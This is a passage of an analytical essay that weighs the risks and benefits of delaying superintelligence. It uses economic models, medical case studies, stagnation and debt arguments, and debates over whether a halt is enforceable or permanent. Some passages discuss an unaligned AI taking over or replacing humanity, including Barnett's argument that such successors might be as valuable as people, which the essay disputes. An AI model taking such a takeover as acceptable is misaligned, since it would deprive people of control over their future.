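Jones gives no figure for γ = 1.5, a common estimate, but his formula yields a cut-off of about 10 percent for growth alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same divide in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. When γ is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth.

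Lower mortality changes the answer because it gives people more years instead of richer ones, and extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 percent, so a steady flow of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times. Fifty is 75 percent of 67, so longer lives alone justify a risk of 25 percent, which accounts for most of the last column. Jones (2025) says in his slides that each person dies either of cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

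Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health, since more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. The birth rate in this model stays the same, so longer lives mean permanently faster population growth. Jones checks this with a simpler model with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for that.

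This appears to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones, like Bostrom in his first calculation, compares AI now with no AI ever. In Jones's model, people who decline the gamble never get longer lives by any other route. If they could have the same medicine 30 years later at a much lower risk, a planner who cared about the distant future would wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his cut-offs apply once it cannot. A later extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

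Money, like time, can reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

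### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists doubt that slower growth is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, now an investor, first made this case alone, and *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes his summary: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He later developed the argument with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which begins with a world where the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology.

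Suppose humanity is in a stage of technology with a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and that reaching a safer stage will take a century at the present pace. The total risk is about 18 percent. At twice the pace, the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 9.5 percent. If progress stops, the danger never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those stand-offs would end in disaster.

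Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they accept stricter rules on dangerous technology. The yearly risk first rises with technology, then falls as safety spending catches up. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In its model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, the same condition that makes Jones's planner cautious.

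The benefit of speed is modest in their example. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today, jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 65 percent. In the timing model above, ten years of safety work lowers the launch risk from 20 to 7 percent. A jump that brought superintelligence ten years closer without also advancing safety research would therefore add 13 percentage points of launch risk, in exchange for a gain of less than one point in the chance of long-term survival.

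Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result holds only when progress is balanced. Speeding up a dangerous technology without also speeding up its safeguards can guarantee a catastrophe that people might otherwise have avoided. The result also weakens if governments respond badly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that they are arguing against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner.

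A more serious problem with applying the argument to AI is that the danger may come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early version of the paper objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk should fall to near zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The 2024 paper considers this possibility. If each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it appears, going faster doesn't change the total risk. If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster raises the total, at least before policy responds. A good policy response widens the range of cases in which going faster lowers the total, partly because the model lets one safety measure cover several projects. The authors note that this is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for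 equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

Launching superintelligence is mostly a risk of this kind, and both Jones's analysis and the timing model represent it that way. The growth argument is therefore a good reason not to halt technology in general, but a weak reason to hurry the launch. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is also more cautious. It concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high, so the world could still exceed it.

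### If AI replaced humanity

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects the use of *Astronomical Waste* to justify delay. As he describes it in *The standard case for delaying AI*, the argument starts from the claim that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than faster progress, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value. He thinks an asteroid would do that, since it would leave nobody behind, but an AI that killed humanity would still exist, and its successors might fill the galaxies in larger numbers than people ever could. A total utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing without caring whose it is, has no built-in reason to prefer human descendants.

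If he is right, the huge numbers of future beings no longer count against a dangerous launch. We would then have to weigh the harm to people alive now against the chance that faster progress might save some of them, which returns us to the calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett concludes that work on alignment may be neutral from a total utilitarian standpoint. He concedes that his argument would be much weaker if such work made future beings more likely to be conscious, but he wants supporters of delay to prove that it does.

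They don't need to prove it, because delay loses so little value on the view Barnett is discussing. Suppose the AI civilisation that replaced humanity would be worth, on average, 99 percent as much as the one humanity would have built with aligned AI. Cutting the chance of replacement by one percentage point would then save a ten-thousandth of the future's value, which is as much as 100,000 years of delay would lose. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or the AI one is better.

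A future run by unaligned AI could be better than a human one, and the case against this is not strong. One critic commenting on Barnett's post lists several reasons to rate unaligned AI lower but admits that none is clear and strong. The same uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because nobody could reverse a takeover by machines that turned out to feel nothing. If humanity survived, it could still hand the future to AI after learning whether the machines were conscious.

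## Check whether civilisation's problems need superintelligence soon

The calculations so far assume that people can get the benefits of superintelligence now or later. If civilisation faces a problem that only superintelligence could solve, waiting is more dangerous, because civilisation could collapse before the solution arrives. Testing such a claim means asking when the problem becomes severe, whether it threatens civilisation or only prosperity, what else could solve it, and whether present or specialised AI would be enough. The table gives short answers for the problems that come up most often.

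| Problem | When is it severe? | What does it threaten? | What else could solve it? | Would present or specialised AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and ageing | Already | Individual lives | Ordinary medical research | Perhaps for many diseases; nobody knows for ageing |
| Stagnation and falling population | Slowly, over decades and then centuries | Prosperity first | More researchers, higher birth rates | Probably, for several decades |
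| Public debt | In the 2030s for US pensions | Prosperity | Taxes, later retirement, lower spending | It could help, but the main obstacle is political |
| Climate change | Already, and worsening | Lives and prosperity, with a small chance of worse | Clean energy, rules on emissions | It could make clean technology cheaper |
| Engineered pandemics | Unknown, possibly soon | Civilisation | Vaccines, monitoring, control of dangerous materials | It helps defenders and attackers |

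### The compressed century

The best-known medical claim is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, medicine would advance as far as human biologists would have taken it in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The likely results he lists include treatments for nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He presents all of these predictions as educated guesses.

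Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

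Somebody cleverer might have discovered CRISPR sooner, but it is an example chosen with hindsight. For each idea that worked, others looked as promising and failed in the laboratory. Much of the time research takes is spent finding out which ideas work.

Clinical trials take longer still. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, since researchers need large trials to detect a small benefit. A drug with a large effect should get through trials faster, and he cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. He allows about a year for each new drug. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because Covid was spreading fast, so researchers soon had enough infections to compare. A treatment for ageing might take decades to show its effect, as Amodei acknowledges. He hopes scientists will find reliable biomarkers, measurements that show early whether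 a treatment is slowing ageing.

Much depends on the trials. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treatment now takes 5 years of research followed by 7 years of trials and approval.

| What changes | Research | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Present AI makes research 3 times faster | 1.7 years | 7 years | 8.7 years |
| Superintelligence makes research 10 times faster | 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years |
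| Superintelligence also cuts trials to Amodei's figure | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |

Superintelligence would deliver the treatment only 14 months sooner than present AI if trials take as long as they do now, but about seven years sooner if it cuts trials to a year. Anyone who says that a cure needs superintelligence should therefore explain how it would shorten the trials, and why governments could not shorten them without it. The example leaves out drugs that fail, and avoiding those failures is a better argument for more intelligence. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a machine that could identify the successful ones in advance would save a great deal of time and money.

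### What AI has done for medicine so far

Early results from drugs developed with AI are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug keeps people alive. In May 2025, another company, Recursion, dropped a drug that it had used machine learning to match to a disease of blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

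Specialised AI can thus bring a promising drug to patients, but the drug must still go through the same trials as any other. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician and researcher, argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back a cure more than a shortage of intelligence does. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), she calls the promise of a cure false and says it serves to justify a dangerous race. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in *F Cancer* that he agrees with much of her essay, especially its objection to the idea that technology alone will solve the problem.

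Amodei anticipated the point about data. He writes that AI could act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents better ways to measure, and that people are wrong to picture it as a tool for analysing data scientists already have. If he is right, AI can work on the problem of poor data. His answer on incentives is weaker, since a more intelligent machine doesn't change which drugs are profitable to develop or what hospitals are willing to share.

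The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more general doubt in *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They think scientific progress has been slowing even as scientists produce more work. In their view, companies and governments are using AI to raise output without knowing what the real bottleneck is, which they compare to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue. This is a reason not to count papers or candidate drugs as progress, but it doesn't rule out that a more capable AI could help with the bottleneck too.

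Medicine keeps improving in the meantime. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and says that the present pace of human science would eliminate most cancer this century. If that rate continued, cancer death rates would fall by 4 percent during a two-year delay, 18 percent over ten years and 45 percent over thirty. The 95 percent reduction he describes would take almost 150 years. A delay would therefore lead to more deaths, and the earlier calculations include them. But people have always lived with cancer and old age, and neither means that civilisation must build superintelligence by a certain date.

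### A patient who would rather wait

Yudkowsky and Soares complained that nobody had asked the sick whether they wanted to gamble on superintelligence. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, answers for herself in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). She hopes that superhuman AI will be delayed, despite her own high risk of cancer. At 20, she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Amodei, who was then researching early cancer detection, became her mentor. She is now 35, and surgeons have recently removed her ovaries. Women with her mutation face a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40.

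One reason is that she doesn't expect it to cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can practise without limit and get immediate feedback, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Cancer researchers have limited data, their trials take years, and they cannot experiment freely on patients. She adds that medicine has not yet made full use of existing AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data and now tell an AI what they want in plain English.

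Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if a cancer cure were its only effect, but she worries that it also brings dangers that institutions are not ready for. She gives the example of Anthropic's model Fable 5. When Anthropic released it, the company feared that people would use it to make biological weapons, so it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. This made the model less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker ones. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

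Her essay describes one well-informed patient's preference. Others in her position may want the gamble, and someone with months to live has more reason to. But the Fable 5 episode weakens the assumption that faster AI always means faster medicine. If developers have to block access to a model's knowledge of biology because they cannot make it safe, time spent on safety also helps make the model useful to doctors.

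### Move the computing power instead

If present AI could do more for patients, companies could use more of their computing power for that, as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes in Townhall. He cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run their models for users, and says the rest goes towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human work. He wants the companies to commit at least 75 percent to businesses, researchers and the public, and outside evaluators to check that they do. He also wants the president to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, towards curing cancer before his term ends. Developers have already promised the programme $2.4 billion worth of computing.

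If total computing power stayed the same, raising users' share from 40 to 75 percent would nearly double the computing power available to them and cut the rest by more than half. Medicine would not necessarily benefit, because companies could meet the target by serving more office software and entertainment. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts toward the target, since a model runs in much the same way whether it writes code for its successor or for a customer.

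The deadline is hard to believe. The president's term ends in January 2029, and Thayer calls a cure by then "very doable", arguing that computing may now be the bottleneck in medical research. Even Amodei, who assumes far more powerful AI than exists today, expects it to take 5 to 10 years. But the proposal doesn't depend on that date. A company that turned its machines over to medical researchers next year would help some patients without launching anything.

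Rodriguez (2026) similarly argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's models, which she thinks could transform science and medicine on their own. Nobody has measured how much today's models could achieve, so this is a forecast like Amodei's, but it assumes less. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise name gene therapy and cancer vaccines as fields where researchers have only begun to find out what is possible.

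### Stagnation and a shrinking population

The investor Peter Thiel has argued since 2011 that technological progress slowed after the 1970s and that economic stagnation followed, a thesis to which The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* is devoted. He sees AI as almost the only exception. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* quotes him as saying that we should try AI because "the alternative is total stagnation". In another writer's reconstruction of his argument, *EA as Antichrist*, stagnation is dangerous because without growth, people fight over a limited pool of resources. Since only AI seems likely to bring growth soon, the argument goes, people should accept more risk to get it.

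Thiel's critics dispute his account of stagnation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that many small advances can combine into a large one, as they did in the internet. Even if Thiel is right, the West has already survived fifty years of stagnation, so a few more years would probably not be fatal. His remark also compares AI with having no AI, so it doesn't address proposals to stop at today's models or develop better ones more slowly.

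Population decline gives economists a more precise reason to worry. Jones, whose work on extinction risk appeared in the last section, published *The End of Economic Growth?* in 2022. In his model, people have ideas, ideas make everyone richer, and fewer people have fewer ideas. If the population shrinks at a rate η per year and income per person grows at a rate g to begin with, growth after t years is

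g · e^(−ηt),

and income never rises above e^(g/η) times its starting level. With 2 percent growth and a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, the limit is e², or about 7.4 times today's income. Progress then stops while the population goes on dwindling, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. If superintelligence could be ready in 2030, a thirty-year delay would still bring it at least two decades before the peak. If the population then fell by 1 percent a year, it would take more than 230 years to reach 1 billion.

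The peak may be the wrong date to look at, because the model depends on the number of people producing new ideas, and the populations of China, Japan and Germany have already peaked. The figures below apply Jones's formula to a harsher case, in which the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year today.

| Length of delay | Growth rate by then | Income compared with today | Income lost to the decline in researchers |
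|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.96% | 4% higher | 0.04% |
| 10 years | 1.8% | 21% higher | 1% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 68% higher | 8% |

After thirty years, people would be 68 percent richer instead of 82 percent richer. The long-run limit is much lower if new ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If that effect is about as strong as economists have estimated for the United States, income would level off at about 1.9 times today's. People would still be 37 percent richer after thirty years, compared with 41 percent if the number of researchers had held steady.

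Jones does find one kind of deadline. In a version of the model where society can choose its birth rate, a country that waits too long to raise it can end up unable to escape the Empty Planet, even with the best policy from then on. This is a reason to act on birth rates or the supply of researchers well before the decline has run for centuries, but not much of a reason to launch superintelligence this decade. In the harsher case, the world would lose 26 percent of its researchers over thirty years. AI would make up for the loss if it made each remaining researcher 35 percent more productive, which is a modest gain to expect from systems that already write code and analyse data.

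### Debt and climate change

Economists and officials in the United States worry about how to pay for Social Security, the public pension, and Medicare, which pays for the healthcare of the old. Amodei expects AI-driven medicine to improve the outlook radically by changing the ratio of workers to pensioners, but he doesn't say that only AI could improve it. Longer lives wouldn't help by themselves, since a government that paid pensions from 67 to people who lived to 150 would soon run out of money. The gain depends on healthy old people working for longer, and lawmakers would have to raise the pension age to get it.

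Superintelligence may also come too late to help Social Security. In 2025, the program's trustees projected that its retirement fund would run out in 2033, after which taxes would still cover about 77 percent of promised benefits. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and took 5 to 10 years to transform medicine, the benefits would come between 2035 and 2040, even if nobody delayed building it. Congress can raise taxes or trim benefits before the fund runs out, and a 23 percent cut would be painful for pensioners but would not end civilisation.

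Amodei makes the modest claim that AI will make it much cheaper to limit climate damage by improving clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. Others go further. The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) quotes Altman's promise of "fixing the climate" and disagrees with people who would use more energy on AI now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage later.

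The chapter argues that intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity, since bats, chimpanzees and people are each good at different things. A machine could therefore far exceed us in some abilities and lack others. A machine with every ability to the highest degree might solve any problem that can be solved, but nobody knows how to build one, and its answer could come too late. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack the abilities a given problem needs. Climate change is hard largely because so many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist.

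The point about coordination is the strongest, and Amodei's own essay supports it. He cites nuclear power as a technology that works well but has had much less effect than it could have, because of regulation and misplaced fears. A superintelligence might invent something cheaper and more popular than nuclear power, but countries would still have to agree to build it.

The chapter is less convincing about AI. Much of its evidence that current systems have serious cognitive gaps dates from 2024 or earlier, and the systems have improved a lot since. It also goes too far in suggesting that the attempt to build superintelligence could cause human extinction by worsening climate change, a risk that Ord rates far below the risk from AI. The chapter's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Extra emissions are a known harm, and people who would accept them should explain what the machine would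 do about the climate, and by when.

### When specialised tools are too slow

The best reply to all this is that specialised AI speeds up only part of the work. If a tool eliminates a step that takes a tenth of a project's time, the other nine-tenths take as long as before. This is why Amodei wants AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does. Planned Obsolescence's *The Costs of Caution* argues that anyone who thinks we might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of doing it far sooner with advanced AI. A treatment for ageing that arrives in 2045 could save someone who is 60 now, but one that arrives in 2100 would probably be too late for them.

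A commenter on that essay replies that an amazing future, including a cure for cancer, doesn't require AGI, and that there is a middle course between stopping AI and going all in. That course leaves many options, because AI doesn't have to be either a single-purpose tool or a superintelligence. Pierson's students already use general-purpose models in many parts of their research. The method is also open, since AlphaFold is not a large language model and Amodei allows that powerful AI might have a different design from today's LLMs. We don't know how much of his compressed century a merely competent AI colleague could deliver, and for ageing in particular it could be very little.

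The reply is stronger when the danger is growing. Engineered pandemics are the clearest case, because the tools for making a pathogen may spread faster than governments can control them. The forecast about infectious disease in Amodei's essay covers only natural diseases, so he doesn't promise protection against engineered ones. Existing defences include rapid vaccines, sewage monitoring for new diseases, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA, but all of them depend on institutions that may be slow.

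We can use the timing model from the last section to see how a growing danger changes the answer. Suppose the launch risk still starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The danger from pandemics starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every five years, and a successful launch would end it.

| Launch after | Chance of a catastrophe during the wait | Launch risk by then | Humanity's chance of coming through |
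|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | None | 20% | 80% |
| 2 years | 0.2% | 16% | 84% |
| 10 years | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 30 years | 37% | 0.8% | 63% |

If the danger grows over time, the best wait is about 13 years, compared with 29 if it stays constant. A thirty-year pause, which looked sensible under constant danger, would then be worse than launching at once. People who favour very long delays should take this result seriously, because it assumes only that some threat keeps growing and that nothing short of superintelligence can stop it.

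It still doesn't favour launching this year, and the second requirement is strong. If better vaccines and controls could hold the danger at its present level, the best wait would go back to 29 years. AI may also be contributing to the threat's growth, as Anthropic feared when it restricted Fable 5. Slower AI development would then slow that growth, and if the danger doubled every ten years instead of every five, the best wait would be about 18 years.

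## Check whether the technology can be held back, and whether it would return

The earlier calculations assume that people can wait for a while and then go ahead. People often dispute this in one of two ways. Some say that nobody can stop advanced AI, so planning a delay is pointless. Others say that if people did stop, they would never start again, so even a short delay might mean losing all the benefits of advanced AI.

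People sometimes claim both that AI cannot be stopped and that a pause would end it for good, but these claims are hard to reconcile. If the rewards of AI are too great for any company or government to resist, they should also bring developers back after a pause. And if a pause would end AI for good, then people are able to stop it. Both claims could hold only in a narrow case, where nobody can halt AI while investors are paying for it, but those investors would never return if the funding were interrupted.

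### The case that nobody can stop it

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course that people's choices do little to change. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, defended a strong version in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. The essay compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

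On this view, an invention appears once the earlier inventions it depends on exist, and it hardly matters who makes it. Much of the evidence comes from simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so if Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones soon afterwards. Ten years later, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap way to make aluminium.

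The economic part of the argument is that employers save money by replacing workers with cheaper machines, and countries that refuse such machines fall behind others. Determinists discount the usual counterexamples because they think people have given up only technologies they could easily do without. For instance, hardly anyone needs a cloned child, but the great powers have kept their nuclear weapons.

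When two people invent the same thing independently, as happened with the telephone, one inventor's refusal makes little difference. This suggests that a company is unlikely to stop AI by stopping alone. It doesn't show what would happen if governments restrained every inventor at once, because nobody tried to stop the telephone. The examples are also selective, since historians write more often about things that two people invented than about things that nobody pursued.

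Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that people held back despite good reasons to pursue them in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her examples include geoengineering, the genetic modification of humans, and a vaccine against group A strep, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. US regulators barred human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, after some children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, adds biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. He concedes that a halt to AGI would be harder to verify and that people would have more reason to break it.

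How much these examples count depends on who would have gained from going ahead. A strep vaccine could have saved many lives, but no company expected to make a fortune from it and no country would have gained power over its rivals, whereas AI offers both. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Grace's list disproves the claim that people never turn down a valuable technology, but it includes nothing that as many rich companies wanted as badly as they want AI.

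Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has given a reason to doubt that those companies are trapped. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, he points out that a catastrophe would kill the developers too and make their shares worthless, so they can't keep the gains from speed and leave the danger to others. He thinks companies move fast because they disagree with their critics about the size of the risk and the value of growth. If he is right, stronger evidence of danger could persuade companies to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the future is already written.

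A halt also has to cover something that inspectors can find. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers to use that control. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training.

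Algorithms are much harder to police, as Carlsmith says, and better algorithms make any hidden chips more dangerous. Suppose a secret project escapes the halt with 1 percent of the computing power needed to train today's best model. If researchers double the efficiency of training every year, that 1 percent will be enough in under seven years. If the halt also slows research, so that each doubling takes two years, it will be enough in about 13. Governments could therefore hold AI back for some years by controlling chips alone, but to halt it for several decades they would also have to restrain research.

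Some advocates of a halt point out that governments have already acted. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira welcomed the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 as a precedent, though he thought officials had acted for bad reasons and without considering China. But the order applied to one company's finished product, which is much easier to stop than research in several countries.

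Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* blames the industry for convincing itself and much of Washington that nobody can stop AI. This belief can help make itself true, because politicians who think a halt is impossible won't build the means to enforce one. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, so not everyone in the industry shares the belief.

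When AI must be built depends on whether people can delay it by a few years, and determinism gives little evidence about that. Even the stream in Mechanize's comparison can be dammed for a time. Someone who argues for launching AI this decade because it is inevitable has to show that it is inevitable this decade, not just eventually.

### The case that a halt would be permanent

The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) makes the now-or-never argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that humanity may never get a better chance than it has now.

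The reasoning begins with the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power. Developers can get more computing power as chips improve, a trend known as Moore's law, or as investors pay for more chips. Moore's law works slowly, so the recent speed comes from investment, and wolajacy says that progress stops looking exponential after accounting for spending. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, which would leave only Moore's law to drive progress.

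As a hypothetical example of how long such a slump might last, suppose that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as today's largest training run, and that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years.

| What happens to spending | Time until developers can afford the run |
|---|---|
| The boom continues, and computing power grows fourfold a year | 3 years |
| Spending stays at today's level | 13 years |
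| Spending falls by 90 percent and never recovers | 20 years |
| The same fall, but better algorithms also halve the computing needed every two years | 10 years |

Even if spending never recovers, the chance comes back after 20 years, or after 40 if chips improve half as fast. The premises therefore support a long delay, but not a permanent one without further argument.

A 20-year slump could still take many years of life from people alive today. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the slump would lower their average remaining life from 1,120 years to about 840. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the slump would be better than launching at once, raising the average from 700 years to about 810. Both results assume that safety research continues. If the slump also ended funding for that research, people would suffer the delay without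 getting a safer launch, and the argument against pausing would be much stronger.

It is uncertain whether a pause would cause a slump. To show that markets are easily frightened, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang. The episode supports wolajacy's point about investors, but it also shows that a government may step in when it wants the boom to continue.

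Companies would also still have products to sell during a pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Like Rodriguez, the columnist expects years of benefits from today's systems alone, but thinks getting them would require more data centres. If so, investors could keep funding data centres while training was paused. Share prices might still drop sharply, because many investors are presumably paying for future models rather than present ones.

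Developers that pause could make a restart easier by keeping their staff, since they would still have most of the skills they needed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop.

Grace rejected the fear of a permanent halt in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), about three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared. She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares those who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks they trust their own generation to act far more than they trust later ones. She finds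 their view so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something.

She may be missing the difference between forgetting a technology and failing to return to it. A series of short extensions could add up to the permanent ban that Bostrom fears, without anyone having chosen it. Each extension could look reasonable, because another year of safety work nearly always removes a little more risk.

Repeatedly extending a pause does not by itself make it permanent. Suppose a government reviews a pause every year and has a 20 percent chance of lifting it each time. The pause would last five years on average and have about a 1 percent chance of lasting more than 20. It could become permanent if lifting it grew steadily harder, perhaps because officials built their careers on the pause while developers found other work. If the chance of lifting it started at 20 percent and halved every year, the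 pause would have about a 65 percent chance of never ending.

Whether a pause ends therefore depends a lot on how governments design it. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, since inspectors may need to see secret algorithms, but without it nobody is responsible for ending the halt. Governments also have to agree to continue the pause if the treaty expires, but to end it if the treaty has unlimited duration. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, as Bostrom notes, even though they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Others who want a halt, including Obsolete's author, want to stop the whole project permanently, so wolajacy's fear has some basis.

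To judge whether that fear justifies launching now, one can ask how likely a permanent halt would have to be. Count never launching as no better than extinction, which is harsher than most people would accept. Assume again that the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, and ignore every other danger. With a launch risk of p₀ today and p after the pause, waiting is better as long as the chance of a permanent halt is below

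1 − (1 − p₀)/(1 − p).

| Length of planned pause | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent halt, from a 20% launch risk | From a 50% launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 16% |
| 10 years | 14% | 39% |

If a future without superintelligence were worth half as much as a successful launch, the 14 percent would rise to 30. When the launch risk is low and the pause is short, even a small chance of a permanent halt can outweigh the benefit of pausing, because two years of safety work would reduce the risk by only about four percentage points. Someone who expects a launch to be fairly safe can reasonably object to a pause that has even a one-in-ten chance of never ending. But someone who puts the risk at 50 percent has to think a permanent halt quite likely before the now-or-never argument succeeds.

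### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

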